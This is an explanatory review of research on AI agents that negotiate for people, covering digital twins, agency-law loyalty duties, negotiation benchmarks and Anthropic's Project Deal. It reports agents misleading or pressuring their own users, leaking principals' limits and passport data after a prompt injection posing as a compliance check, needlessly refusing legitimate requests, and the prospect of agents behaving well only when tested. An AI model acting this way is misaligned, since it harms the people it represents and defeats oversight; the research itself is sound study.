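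The money games are the part of this study closest to bargaining, and the interviews didn't improve predictions of how people would play them. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how to divide a sum with someone else. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from the person's choice. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 when the sample average was used as the prediction for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players also came closer than the real ones to the choices that earn the most money. An agent with a detailed profile of Ana might therefore hold out for $5 that she would happily have let Ben keep. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without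 showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

### Digital twins on new questions

A harder test is to ask people about things unlike anything in their record. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this with a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They gave each person's answers to a language model to make a digital twin, then invited the people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The twins answered the same questions as the people, and the studies measured 164 outcomes in total.

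Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The twins, which also had hundreds of the person's answers, averaged 0.748, only 0.002 higher.

They did help somewhat in telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between twins' and people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic models give both a 3, and full twins give them 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point, but the twins have the two people in the right order. A delegate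 often needs accurate values as well as the right order. Ana's agent can't decide whether to accept $45 for her bicycle just from knowing that she wants more than most sellers.

A correlation of 0.20 is low and means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, but the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Park and colleagues report progress with a later model. Peng's twins resembled the generic model more than the people they represented, whereas Park's richest simulations agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with the generic model on 64%.

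The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining difference. Park and colleagues tested views on topics such as religion, family and politics, and estimate that the interviews directly answered about 10% of the questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about another 40%, whereas few people's records contain anything about hiring algorithms. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues used the same public dataset to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies and again found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Newer models and fuller records improved some measures, but did not reliably help identify who differed. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), models predicted personality scores from people's own writing, and most models' predictions stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone.

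As of late 2026, a model given a long interview with a willing person can predict that person's settled opinions nearly as well as the person's own earlier answers can. It does much worse on unfamiliar questions, and on choices about money it may do no better than an average. This makes it poorly suited to act as a delegate, since delegates mostly make choices about money in situations their principals didn't foresee. Trading agents also rarely get a two-hour interview with their principals.

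### When there is no settled answer to copy

All these tests treat a person's answer as the correct one for the model to match. But Park's participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks. Some presumably misread a question or changed their minds, and others may have had no view until somebody asked.

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone offers Ana a guitar for her bicycle and she can't say which she would rather have. If she were indifferent, an extra $5 with the guitar would make her prefer the trade. If she still can't decide with the $5 included, she isn't indifferent, and her preferences between the two are incomplete. If she has to rank ten items on a form, she will produce a ranking anyway, and an agent could match it perfectly without learning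 that parts of it were arbitrary.

An agent can harm a person by treating her inability to rank two options as indifference between them. Suppose it swaps Ana's bicycle and her $20 lock for a guitar, then swaps the guitar for an identical bicycle with no lock. She couldn't have ranked the two sides of either swap, so neither looked like a mistake, but she has lost the lock. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a cautious rule for incomplete preferences, which is to keep what one has unless the alternative is definitely better. Following this rule would protect the lock, but it would also mean turning down the guitar, which Ana might have loved.

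The way an agent asks can also change what it learns. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. An agent that asks its principal for prices, as Claude did in Project Deal, may get a different ranking from one that asks her to choose, and it isn't obvious which ranking reflects what she really wants.

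### A seller who changes her mind

Suppose Ana does her own bargaining and starts with a firm price of $55. Ben explains that he wants the bicycle for a club where children learn to do repairs, and she sells it to him for $42. She formed the wish to support the club when she heard about it, and hadn't been concealing it from the start.

Suppose she had sent an agent with the same firm price, and Ben's agent gave it the same reason. If her agent holds out for $55, it obeys her but loses a deal she would have been glad to make. If it accepts $42, it gives up $13 of her money on a guess that she would change her mind on hearing the reason.

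The case would be easier if Ben had pointed out a crack in the frame. Ana wants what the bicycle is worth, and a crack would make it worth less than she thought, so the agent could lower the price without any change in her aims. The case would be worse if Ben had invented the club and kept up the story until she gave in. A perfect model of Ana would predict that she accepts $42 then too. Fidelity must therefore require more than predicting her behaviour accurately, because an agent that only did that would accept the price she was deceived into accepting.

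Philosophers usually reply that the agent should go by what Ana would want if she had accurate information and time to think. This deals with the invented club but helps less with the real one, because she might settle on $42 if she thinks about the children first and $50 if she thinks about her rent first. There may be no fact about which of these is her reflective preference. Even if there is, the agent would be predicting the result of thinking she hasn't done.

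Ana may have sent an agent because she knows she gives in easily to appeals to her generosity. Her instruction to hold at $55 would then already be her reflective judgement, and an agent that accepted less because the other side mentioned children would go against it. But her brief has to make this clear. "Nothing below $55" could mean that she has considered such appeals and wants them ignored, or that she hadn't thought of them. When the brief is unclear on this and the other side's reason bears on something she cares about, the agent should leave the decision to her.

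### What it costs to ask

An agent can ask the person it represents what they want, an option that someone consulting a simulated stakeholder has usually given up. But people delegate to save effort, and Shahidi and colleagues describe users of agents as trading off decision quality against effort. In the simplest version, an agent should ask when the chance that it is wrong, times the loss from a mistake, outweighs the burden of interrupting. If it picks correctly between two options 61% of the time and a mistake costs $10, guessing costs $3.90 on average, so a question that takes a minute is probably worthwhile. If a mistake costs $2, guessing costs 78 cents on average, and most people would rather not be asked.

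It also helps to ask only what the decision needs. An agent that asks someone to compare ten books two at a time can need 22 questions to learn her full ranking, even if it chooses the pairs as well as possible, but it needs only nine to find her favourite.

Small interruptions add up once a person has many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions there come from agents waiting for a human. Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies. A person selling one bicycle won't face anything like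 this many demands on their attention, but someone whose agents negotiate her rent, phone contract and shopping all year round might.

Consulting a person during bargaining can cause further problems. If Ana's agent refuses $35 at once but takes an hour to respond to $45, Ben's agent can guess that $45 is near her limit. Ben may also buy another bicycle while he waits. The wording of the agent's question may influence Ana's answer too. She could easily refuse if told "Ben offers $42, which is $13 below your price" but accept if told "Ben wants it for a children's repair club and can pay $42", even though both are accurate. The agent would do better to forward Ben's own message, at least when Ana has to judge his reasons.

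## Loyalty: what an agent owes the person it acts for

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit and not for anyone else's. Fidelity doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an agent knows everything about how Ana wants to sell her bicycle, including that she needs the money by Friday, would take $40, and has a soft spot for children's charities. Ben's agent could use the same knowledge against her by waiting until Friday, offering $41 and mentioning the repair club. An agent can also be loyal with poor fidelity, for example by holding out for cash on Ana's behalf when she would rather have had the guitar.

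### Duties in agency law

Lawyers have worked out in detail what a human agent owes a principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, picks out five duties that matter in a negotiation:

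- Loyalty means acting for Ana's benefit in everything connected with the sale. Her agent may not take a payment from Ben or secretly act for him.
- Obedience to authority means taking only the steps Ana has allowed. Selling at $45 when her floor is $50 breaks this duty.
- Confidentiality means not passing on what she wants kept private, such as her deadline or her limit.
- Candour means being truthful, for example about what Ben has offered.
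- Diligence means making a proper effort, such as answering Ben's first offer with a higher price.

A breach of confidentiality can cost Ana everything she stood to gain. If her agent tells Ben that $40 is the lowest price she would accept, he has no reason to offer more. At $40, Ben gains the whole surplus and Ana gains nothing, even though she has a buyer and the price is within the limit she gave.

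Ana can release her agent from some of these duties. Under the Restatement, her consent counts if the agent acts in good faith and first discloses the facts that would affect her judgement. An agent may even act for both Ana and Ben in the same sale if it tells them both that it is doing so and deals fairly with each.

None of this automatically applies to AI agents. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain that the law treats software as a tool of the person using it. They also doubt that courts would impose the duty of loyalty on the company behind the software, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. They therefore treat agency law as a template for new legislation, and researchers have begun to use it for tests as well.

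### What one sentence can cost

Liu's benchmark, first released in July 2026 as SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has an AI agent negotiate with a counterparty on behalf of a simulated principal over refunds, medical bills, deposits and second-hand goods. The agent's instructions give a reservation value and a higher threshold above which it may accept without asking. Offers between the two need the principal's approval. In 30% of situations the principal tightens the limit midway, and in 10% of scenarios no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

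A fixed program decides the counterparty's offers. It opens low, closes a set fraction of the gap between its offer and its hidden maximum each round, and accepts any proposal within that maximum. Evidence such as a valid receipt raises the maximum. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers that amount and stays there. Every model therefore faces the same opponent, and Liu can rerun a negotiation with one sentence added to measure what that sentence costs the principal.

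Liu scores a deal by its normalised surplus, (v − r)/(v* − r), where v is the value of the deal, r is the principal's reservation value and v* is the best value a faithful agent could reach. If Ana's reservation value is $40 and the best price her agent could get is $70, a sale at $55 scores 0.5 and a sale at $40 scores 0. Liu tested a simple rule-based agent that shared useful evidence, asked when it had to and kept its principal's secrets. It averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence revealing the principal's reservation value, the average fell to 0.

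That zero follows from how Liu programmed the counterparty, so it measures what a ruthless opponent could take. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Liu also added the sentence to the opening messages of two language models. Among negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the sentence, and in which the model had not revealed the limit on its own, surplus fell by about 0.3.

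The full benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, which pair each of 252 situations with seven counterparty tactics. Liu ran 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 1,435 scenarios set aside for testing. A model achieved "faithful success" if it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models' rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%.

| Agent | Negotiations ending in a deal | Faithful success | Average surplus |
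|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, accepts the first offer | 100% | 0% | −1.48 |
| Rule-based, careful | 82% | 92% | 0.70 |
| Rule-based, careful but reveals the limit | 60% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Best language model (Gemma-4-26B-A4B) | 82% | 75% | 0.32 |
| One of the two weakest (Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B) | 44% | 6% | −0.01 |

The first row shows that the deal rate, a common measure of negotiating agents, can mislead about whether an agent did its duty. An agent that takes the first offer always gets a deal, but in these scenarios it is almost always a bad one. Among the language models, those that closed more deals were usually more faithful too (rank correlation 0.90), because weak models failed at both. But 48% of the models' 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach, ranging from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

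Most models were better at respecting the limit than at keeping it secret. They accepted terms below it in 1–26% of negotiations but revealed it in 2–80%. Revealing the limit can look like tough bargaining. In one dispute with an internet provider, the best model said its client would settle for $165 and would file a formal complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The company paid $145.

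The most damaging tactic was prompt injection, in which the counterparty's message includes instructions to the AI agent. It raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, whereas false urgency and invented company policies had almost no effect. One counterparty disguised its message as an automated compliance check, and the agent replied with its principal's passport number and home address.

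Liu simulated the principals and had each model negotiate each scenario only once. Liu also turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or set it low, and tested none of the leading proprietary models. The best commercial agents may therefore score higher.

### Poor bargains and needless refusals

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested proprietary models, three of them with extended reasoning. In its marketplace test, an agent buys a product from a seller whose opening price is above the buyer's limit. The agents nearly always closed the deal, but at prices that gave the seller almost all of the surplus, which in Ben's case would mean paying close to $70.

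Microsoft scored effort separately from results, by comparing each step an agent took with what a simple, competent negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 did badly on both effort and results in 95% of marketplace tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently in about 90% of tasks but still got poor deals. A duty of diligence concerns effort, so those three arguably met it. Their principals would still have paid too much, so diligence does little to protect a principal whose agent is bad at bargaining. Instructions to fight for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, but raised its share of the available surplus by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

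An agent could keep every secret by refusing to say anything. PrincipalBench, the benchmark in Li and Shi's *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), therefore includes requests that the principal is entitled to make, such as asking for a summary of her own notes. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes.) Nine of the 13 models tested failed in fewer than 20% of tests. Three, including GPT-5, failed in more than half, almost always by refusing a legitimate request. Results also depend on the benchmark. Qwen3.5-27B was the worst of these 13 models but came fifth of the 17 in Liu's tests.

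Li and Shi wrote instructions to make agents more loyal, including a rule to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose claims the agent can't check. In 9 of 12 special test cases, an agent with these instructions refused its own principal because it mistook her for the counterparty. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to 3 of 12.

They also tried several training methods, but none produced a model that rarely leaked and rarely refused. They conclude that the trade-off is structural. Liu found a similar trade-off. When a small model was given their instructions, it committed fewer breaches but closed deals in 26% of negotiations instead of 59%. But Liu's careful rule-based agent kept its secrets and still got good deals, so the tasks don't make the trade-off unavoidable.

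Later training results also suggest that the trade-off in PrincipalBench reflects the methods Li and Shi tried more than a general limit on loyal agents. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models with U − 0.5L, where U is how far a reply advances the principal's task and L is how much private information an opponent can recover from it, both from 0 to 1. A refusal that achieves and leaks nothing scores 0, a fully useful reply that leaks everything scores 0.5, and one that leaks nothing scores 1. Models trained this way leaked 31–44 percentage points less and became up to 11 points more useful. These gains come from single replies to an AI opponent, so they might shrink in a long negotiation.

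Honesty may be harder to combine with loyalty. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

### When the principal stays involved

An agent that is unsure of its mandate can ask its user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it does. Their framework, PRESENT, released in October 2026, has two agents play one of seven bargaining games, such as agreeing on the price of a used car or splitting $100. In one version, each agent reads its user's preferences in its instructions and acts alone. In the other, one agent has to learn the preferences by talking to a user, can consult the user during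 the negotiation, and needs the user's consent to the final deal. Another language model plays the user. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models.

Agents that had a user won their side 13.7% more on average. The gain was 36% when a buyer and seller haggled over one item and 26% when two players split $100, but the study found no significant gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently. Much of the extra money presumably came from the other side. When the user talked with the agent at the start and then left everything to it, the gain was 7%. When the user answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

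The share of agents that misled or improperly pressured the counterparty rose from 2.6% to 5.5%, and longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase. In 14.3% of games, the agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. This happened in 8.6% of games even when the user was passive. One agent told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". None of this misconduct was associated with higher payouts.

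The rate averaged 14.3% but varied widely between models. It was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and without Haiku the average is about 9%. An AI judge identified the misconduct, and the users were simulated, so real users may affect agents differently. Agents with a user also had to find out what that user wanted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the user's presence.

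Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on approval as a safeguard. If Ana's agent tells her Ben won't go above $45 when he has offered $52, her approval of $45 does little to protect her, and under the Restatement it wouldn't excuse a breach of loyalty. This is another reason for an agent to forward the other side's own messages.

### Companies with an interest in the deal

These benchmarks give the agent no reason to favour anyone but its principal, but in practice the company that supplies the agent may have a reason to make it favour someone else. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a company can put secret instructions into an agent's system prompt. If these conflict with what the user wants, the agent may breach the duty of loyalty without the user finding out.

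Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which owns a marketplace, sells advertising and supplies a shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against others, or whether advertising affects the recommendations. Their brief describes an incentive to steer shoppers but includes no measurements of steering.

A company's interests can differ from its user's even if it only takes a commission. Suppose the company behind Ana's agent charges buyers 10% of the price. Ben offers $41, and another buyer might offer $60. If Ana waits and the other buyer backs out, Ben will be gone too, and she will sell to the shop for $40. Waiting risks $1 for a chance of $19 more, so she gains on average if the chance of the better offer, q, is above 5%. The company earns $4.10 if she sells to Ben, $6 if she sells to the other buyer and nothing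 if she sells to the shop, so it gains from waiting only if 6q is more than 4.10, or q is above about 68%. When q is between 5% and 68%, Ana does better by waiting, but the company earns more if the agent sells to Ben.

Human agents respond to this incentive. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that when American estate agents sold their own homes, they kept them on the market about 10 days longer than clients' comparable homes and sold them for almost 4% more.

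Conflicts are sharper if one company supplies both sides' agents. It would know that Ana would take $40 and that Ben would pay $70. It could suggest $55 to both, or use what it knows to favour whichever is the better customer. A human agent in this position would have to tell both Ana and Ben that they were representing both sides. AI companies' terms of service offer little protection. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, observes that providers generally don't contract as fiduciaries with consumers, and the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) found that none of the consumer terms it surveyed expressly accepted loyalty duties.

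### Fiduciary companies and agents of one's own

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose imposing fiduciary duties on the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, starting in fields such as health and finance. The duties would fall on the companies rather than the agents because software can't pay damages. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users. They would also need informed consent for certain high-stakes actions and for any use of people's data beyond their instructions.

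Another approach is to let people bring an agent from a company with no stake in the marketplace. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, combines the two approaches. It would require large platforms to admit agents that users choose, including on sites that now block them. According to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026), it would also stop platforms from deploying "double agents", assistants that work for the platform at the user's expense. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The bill was before a Senate committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed it in July.

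Under the bill, users could not waive the agent's duties, whereas the Restatement lets a well-informed principal consent to a conflict of interest. A strict rule is easier to defend when most people agree to whatever they are shown, but it might rule out free agents funded by advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that providers could move to subscriptions or flat fees, which would be hardest on people with little money, who are supposed to gain the most from a cheap negotiator.

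People could also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company could change the model's instructions for each sale or collect a commission. They would still depend on whoever trained the model and on the model's competence. Liu tested open-weight models, and even the best one failed in a quarter of scenarios.

### Who would notice a breach?

A duty of loyalty does little if nobody can tell when an agent breaks it. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, warns that people may trust agents too much or be unable to assess their performance, and gives this as a reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. But someone who can't judge her agent's work is also unlikely to notice a breach and sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that each user's loss would typically be small, so they don't expect private lawsuits to be enough. They want companies to report serious incidents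 to the FTC.

Some breaches are easy to find in a complete record of the negotiation. Anyone who reads Ana's log can see whether her agent told Ben her limit or sold below her floor. Liu's software checks for such breaches automatically. The AI AGENT Act would require agents to keep records and show them to their users.

Steering leaves less evidence. If a travel agent program books a hotel for $180, the log may omit a better one at $150. Even if the log includes it, the agent might have misjudged what the traveller wanted. Goodman writes that an honest but mistaken inference may be hard to tell apart from favouring the company's interests, and that reliable records of why an agent acted don't yet exist.

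Investigators may not need to know why an agent made a choice, because they can repeat the same request many times, which is impossible with a human agent. They could send the travel agent program a thousand identical requests and change only which hotel pays the program's maker a commission. If a hotel gets more bookings whenever it pays, the commission is influencing the choice. This test would require access to the system and realistic test users. A dishonest company might also make its agent behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

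The AI AGENT Act would let independent bodies certify agents, and courts would presume that a certified agent complies unless someone shows otherwise. A careless certifier could make a disloyal agent harder to challenge. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes plans to rate agents' loyalty with a language model as the judge. In PrincipalBench, three language-model judges agreed perfectly on clear passes and failures, but two that scored a small model's borderline answers agreed little more often than chance.

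A ban on the payments that create the conflict would be easier to enforce, because regulators could look for them in a company's accounts without working out why its agent chose a particular hotel. Under the Restatement, an agent who takes a benefit from the other side without the principal's consent breaches its duty, even if the principal loses nothing by it. A ban would not stop a marketplace from favouring its own products, since no outsider pays it to do so. Shoppers there might be better served by an agent from another company, if the marketplace lets it in.

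## When one side has the better agent

An agent can represent its principal's preferences accurately, reveal none of her private information, and still get her a worse deal because the other side has a better agent. Experimenters can measure this loss by running the same market twice for the same person, with a different AI model bargaining for her each time.

### Project Deal: one office, four markets

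Anthropic did this in Project Deal, an office marketplace it ran in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Each of the 69 employees had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Their agents advertised items, made offers and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack, without anyone approving the deals. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

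Three other markets ran alongside the real one, with the same people and possessions. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed.

People with Opus agents made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when the owner had Haiku and $65 when she had Opus. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic randomised which model people got but not which deals they made, and Opus agents may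 have found better opportunities.

The people with the weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

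This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the split to be statistically significant. If two-thirds of people prefer the stronger agent's results, a test of this size would fail to detect that preference more than half the time. The average fairness rating could also hide complaints. If the ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, someone whose agent sold for too little and paid too much would give ratings that cancel out.

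The participants were also volunteers from a single AI company, trading small items with colleagues using their employer's money. An agent working for a stranger or a retailer might bargain much harder against a weak opponent.

### Larger gaps in simulated markets

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment from Yale. Five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves, in 15,000 negotiations over the same 600 listings. In a third of the listings, no price suited both sides. All the models received the same instructions, apart from their role and reservation value.

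OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. It captured 47% of the surplus on average as a buyer and 77% as a seller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer, with 24%. The buyer's share ranged from 61.8% when o3 bought from a DeepSeek model to 11.6% when Gemini Flash bought from o3. Ben would pay about $51 for Ana's bicycle in the first case and about $67 in the second.

The strongest seller opened at three times its reservation value, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then lowered its price quickly enough to close the deal. Gemini Flash lost as a buyer by conceding too fast. In each round it gave up about 67% of the distance between its last offer and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. If Ben's agent opened at $40 and conceded at Flash's rate, it would offer $60 next and then nearly $67. At o3's rate, it would offer $54 and then about $62. Despite these larger concessions,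 Flash closed 86% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while o3 closed 98%.

A strong opponent can also push a weak agent into breaking its instructions. When no price was acceptable to both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller still sold to o3 below its minimum price in 11.5% of negotiations.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated what such gaps might cost buyers and sellers of electronics, cars and homes. Compared with negotiations where both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid 1–2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7–14% less. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the 14% as lost profit, but that figure is the fall in the sale price, so the loss of profit is larger. A seller who paid $80 for something and gets $86 instead of $100 loses 70% of her profit.

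The weakest models in that study, such as GPT-3.5, were already old and nobody has to use them today, but models released in 2026 still differ in how well they bargain. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models run a simulated online shop for a year. When buying from suppliers, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%.

### Whether the model or the instructions matter more

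In Project Deal, some employees asked for a friendly negotiator, while one told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. The agents did respond to their instructions. When one employee asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", his agent haggled over a bicycle in character. Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions, and found the same in Project Swap.

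Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving $4,000 of surplus to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won. The bonus gave them all the same goal, so differences in what they wanted should not have affected the results.

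Outcomes still varied at least as much as when people haggled over the same car themselves. The wording of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, and their writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%, though the agents had no information about the writers. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. Good hagglers don't necessarily have this skill, since some of the links between personality or gender and results reversed when agents did the bargaining.

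These results can be reconciled, because how much a factor explains depends on how much it varies. Project Deal compared two models of very different strength, while the instructions it classed as aggressive differed from the others mainly in tone. A playbook for the car sale, by contrast, could set the opening offer and the size of each concession. The prices that sellers named in Project Deal were also instructions, and items with higher asking prices sold for more, although they may have been better items. The Yale study couldn't detect an effect of instructions because every model had the same ones, including advice to open aggressively.

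Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied both the agents' patience and the models' capability in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. They set patience by telling both sides how quickly a deal would lose value to each of them with delay. The experiment's design explained part of the variation in how the agents split the surplus, and these figures accounted for 90% of that part. A company can set its agent's patience in the instructions, whatever delay really costs it. More capable models mainly wasted less of the possible surplus. Before counting the cost of delay, the strongest group captured 98.9% of it and the weakest 91.0%. Among models from the same company, the stronger one also tended to get the larger share, but this pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' best models and kept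 only 27% of the surplus.

A better model therefore doesn't guarantee a better deal, and neither does an instruction to be tough. Someone with little money and little experience of AI could have a weaker model and also give it poorer instructions, and paying for a better model would fix only the first problem.

### Why the loser cannot see the loss

Suppose Ben's agent buys the bicycle for $65. He is pleased, because he would have paid $70. A better agent might have got it for $55, but he can't tell that from the deal. Ana's limit could have been $64, in which case no agent could have done much better. Ben might find a blunder in the log, but he couldn't learn from it how Ana's agent would have replied to an offer that his agent never made.

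He would be slow to learn from experience that his agent was worse. Suppose it gets him a price that is $2.50 worse per deal, about the difference in Project Deal, while prices typically vary by $10 for other reasons. Even if he knew the average price a good agent would have paid for each item, he would need about 125 deals to have a good chance of detecting the disadvantage. A company that supplies agents to a million people could detect it in a day. The company would have little reason to tell users of its cheaper model about the disadvantage, other than to sell them a better model.

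Participants in Project Deal did see what might have happened, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before asking for their rankings. Most preferred the stronger agent's results, but not by a clear margin. The markets differed in which items people got as well as in price, and a person who made five deals would have gained only about $13 from better prices. Some participants may have noticed the worse prices and reasonably cared more about something else, such as getting the right book or lamp.

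A loss too small to notice in one purchase can still add up over a lifetime. A household that spends $30,000 a year through an agent and pays 2% too much loses $600 a year.

### Unequal agents and unequal lawyers

People already go to court with unequal lawyers, and they often can't tell how this affects their outcomes either. James Anderson and Paul Heaton studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where the courts assigned one defendant in five to public defenders and the rest to appointed private lawyers. They found in 2012 that public defenders reduced the conviction rate by 19% compared with the appointed lawyers, a difference no defendant could have detected from his own trial.

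In some ways, unequal agents are less troubling. Most people bargain without any help today, so even a mediocre agent may be an improvement, and a good model is easier to share than a good lawyer. A shopper who distrusts her agent can often pay a posted price instead.

Unequal AI agents may be a worse problem than unequal lawyers. A lawyer has to qualify, and a client can sue her for negligence. People hire lawyers for a few important matters, but an agent could be involved in every purchase. A model also tends to make the same mistakes for all its users, so a seller who discovers that it concedes too fast can exploit every user.

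*Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that agents differ from earlier technologies partly because they compete directly with each other. If Ana gets a better agent, Ben's agent may win him less than before, whereas her getting faster internet would not make his connection worse. The paper adds that, on the political philosopher John Rawls's view, access to agents could be a matter of distributive justice, like access to income, because both help people achieve whatever they value.

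Competition can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose that with equal agents, Ana and Ben each gain $15 from the sale of the bicycle. For $4, either can get a better agent that would win $8 from the other. Each is better off upgrading, whatever the other does. If both upgrade, they split the surplus evenly again, but each ends up with $11 after spending $4. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model the design of agents as a game that can leave both sides worse off in this way, and they propose mediation as a remedy. Liang and Xu found that better agents also waste less of the surplus, but the difference between their weakest and strongest groups would add only about $2.40 to a $30 deal, less than the $8 cost of the two upgrades.

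If the upgrade costs a few cents, this problem nearly disappears, and there are signs that good bargaining may become cheap. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a fairly small model trained for haggling reached deals with a stubborn seller in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 using extended reasoning, and won larger discounts. Training doesn't always work so well. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models on examples of bargaining, the models roughly doubled their share of the surplus but closed fewer deals. Further training to win more surplus brought back the deals but eroded the gains in share.

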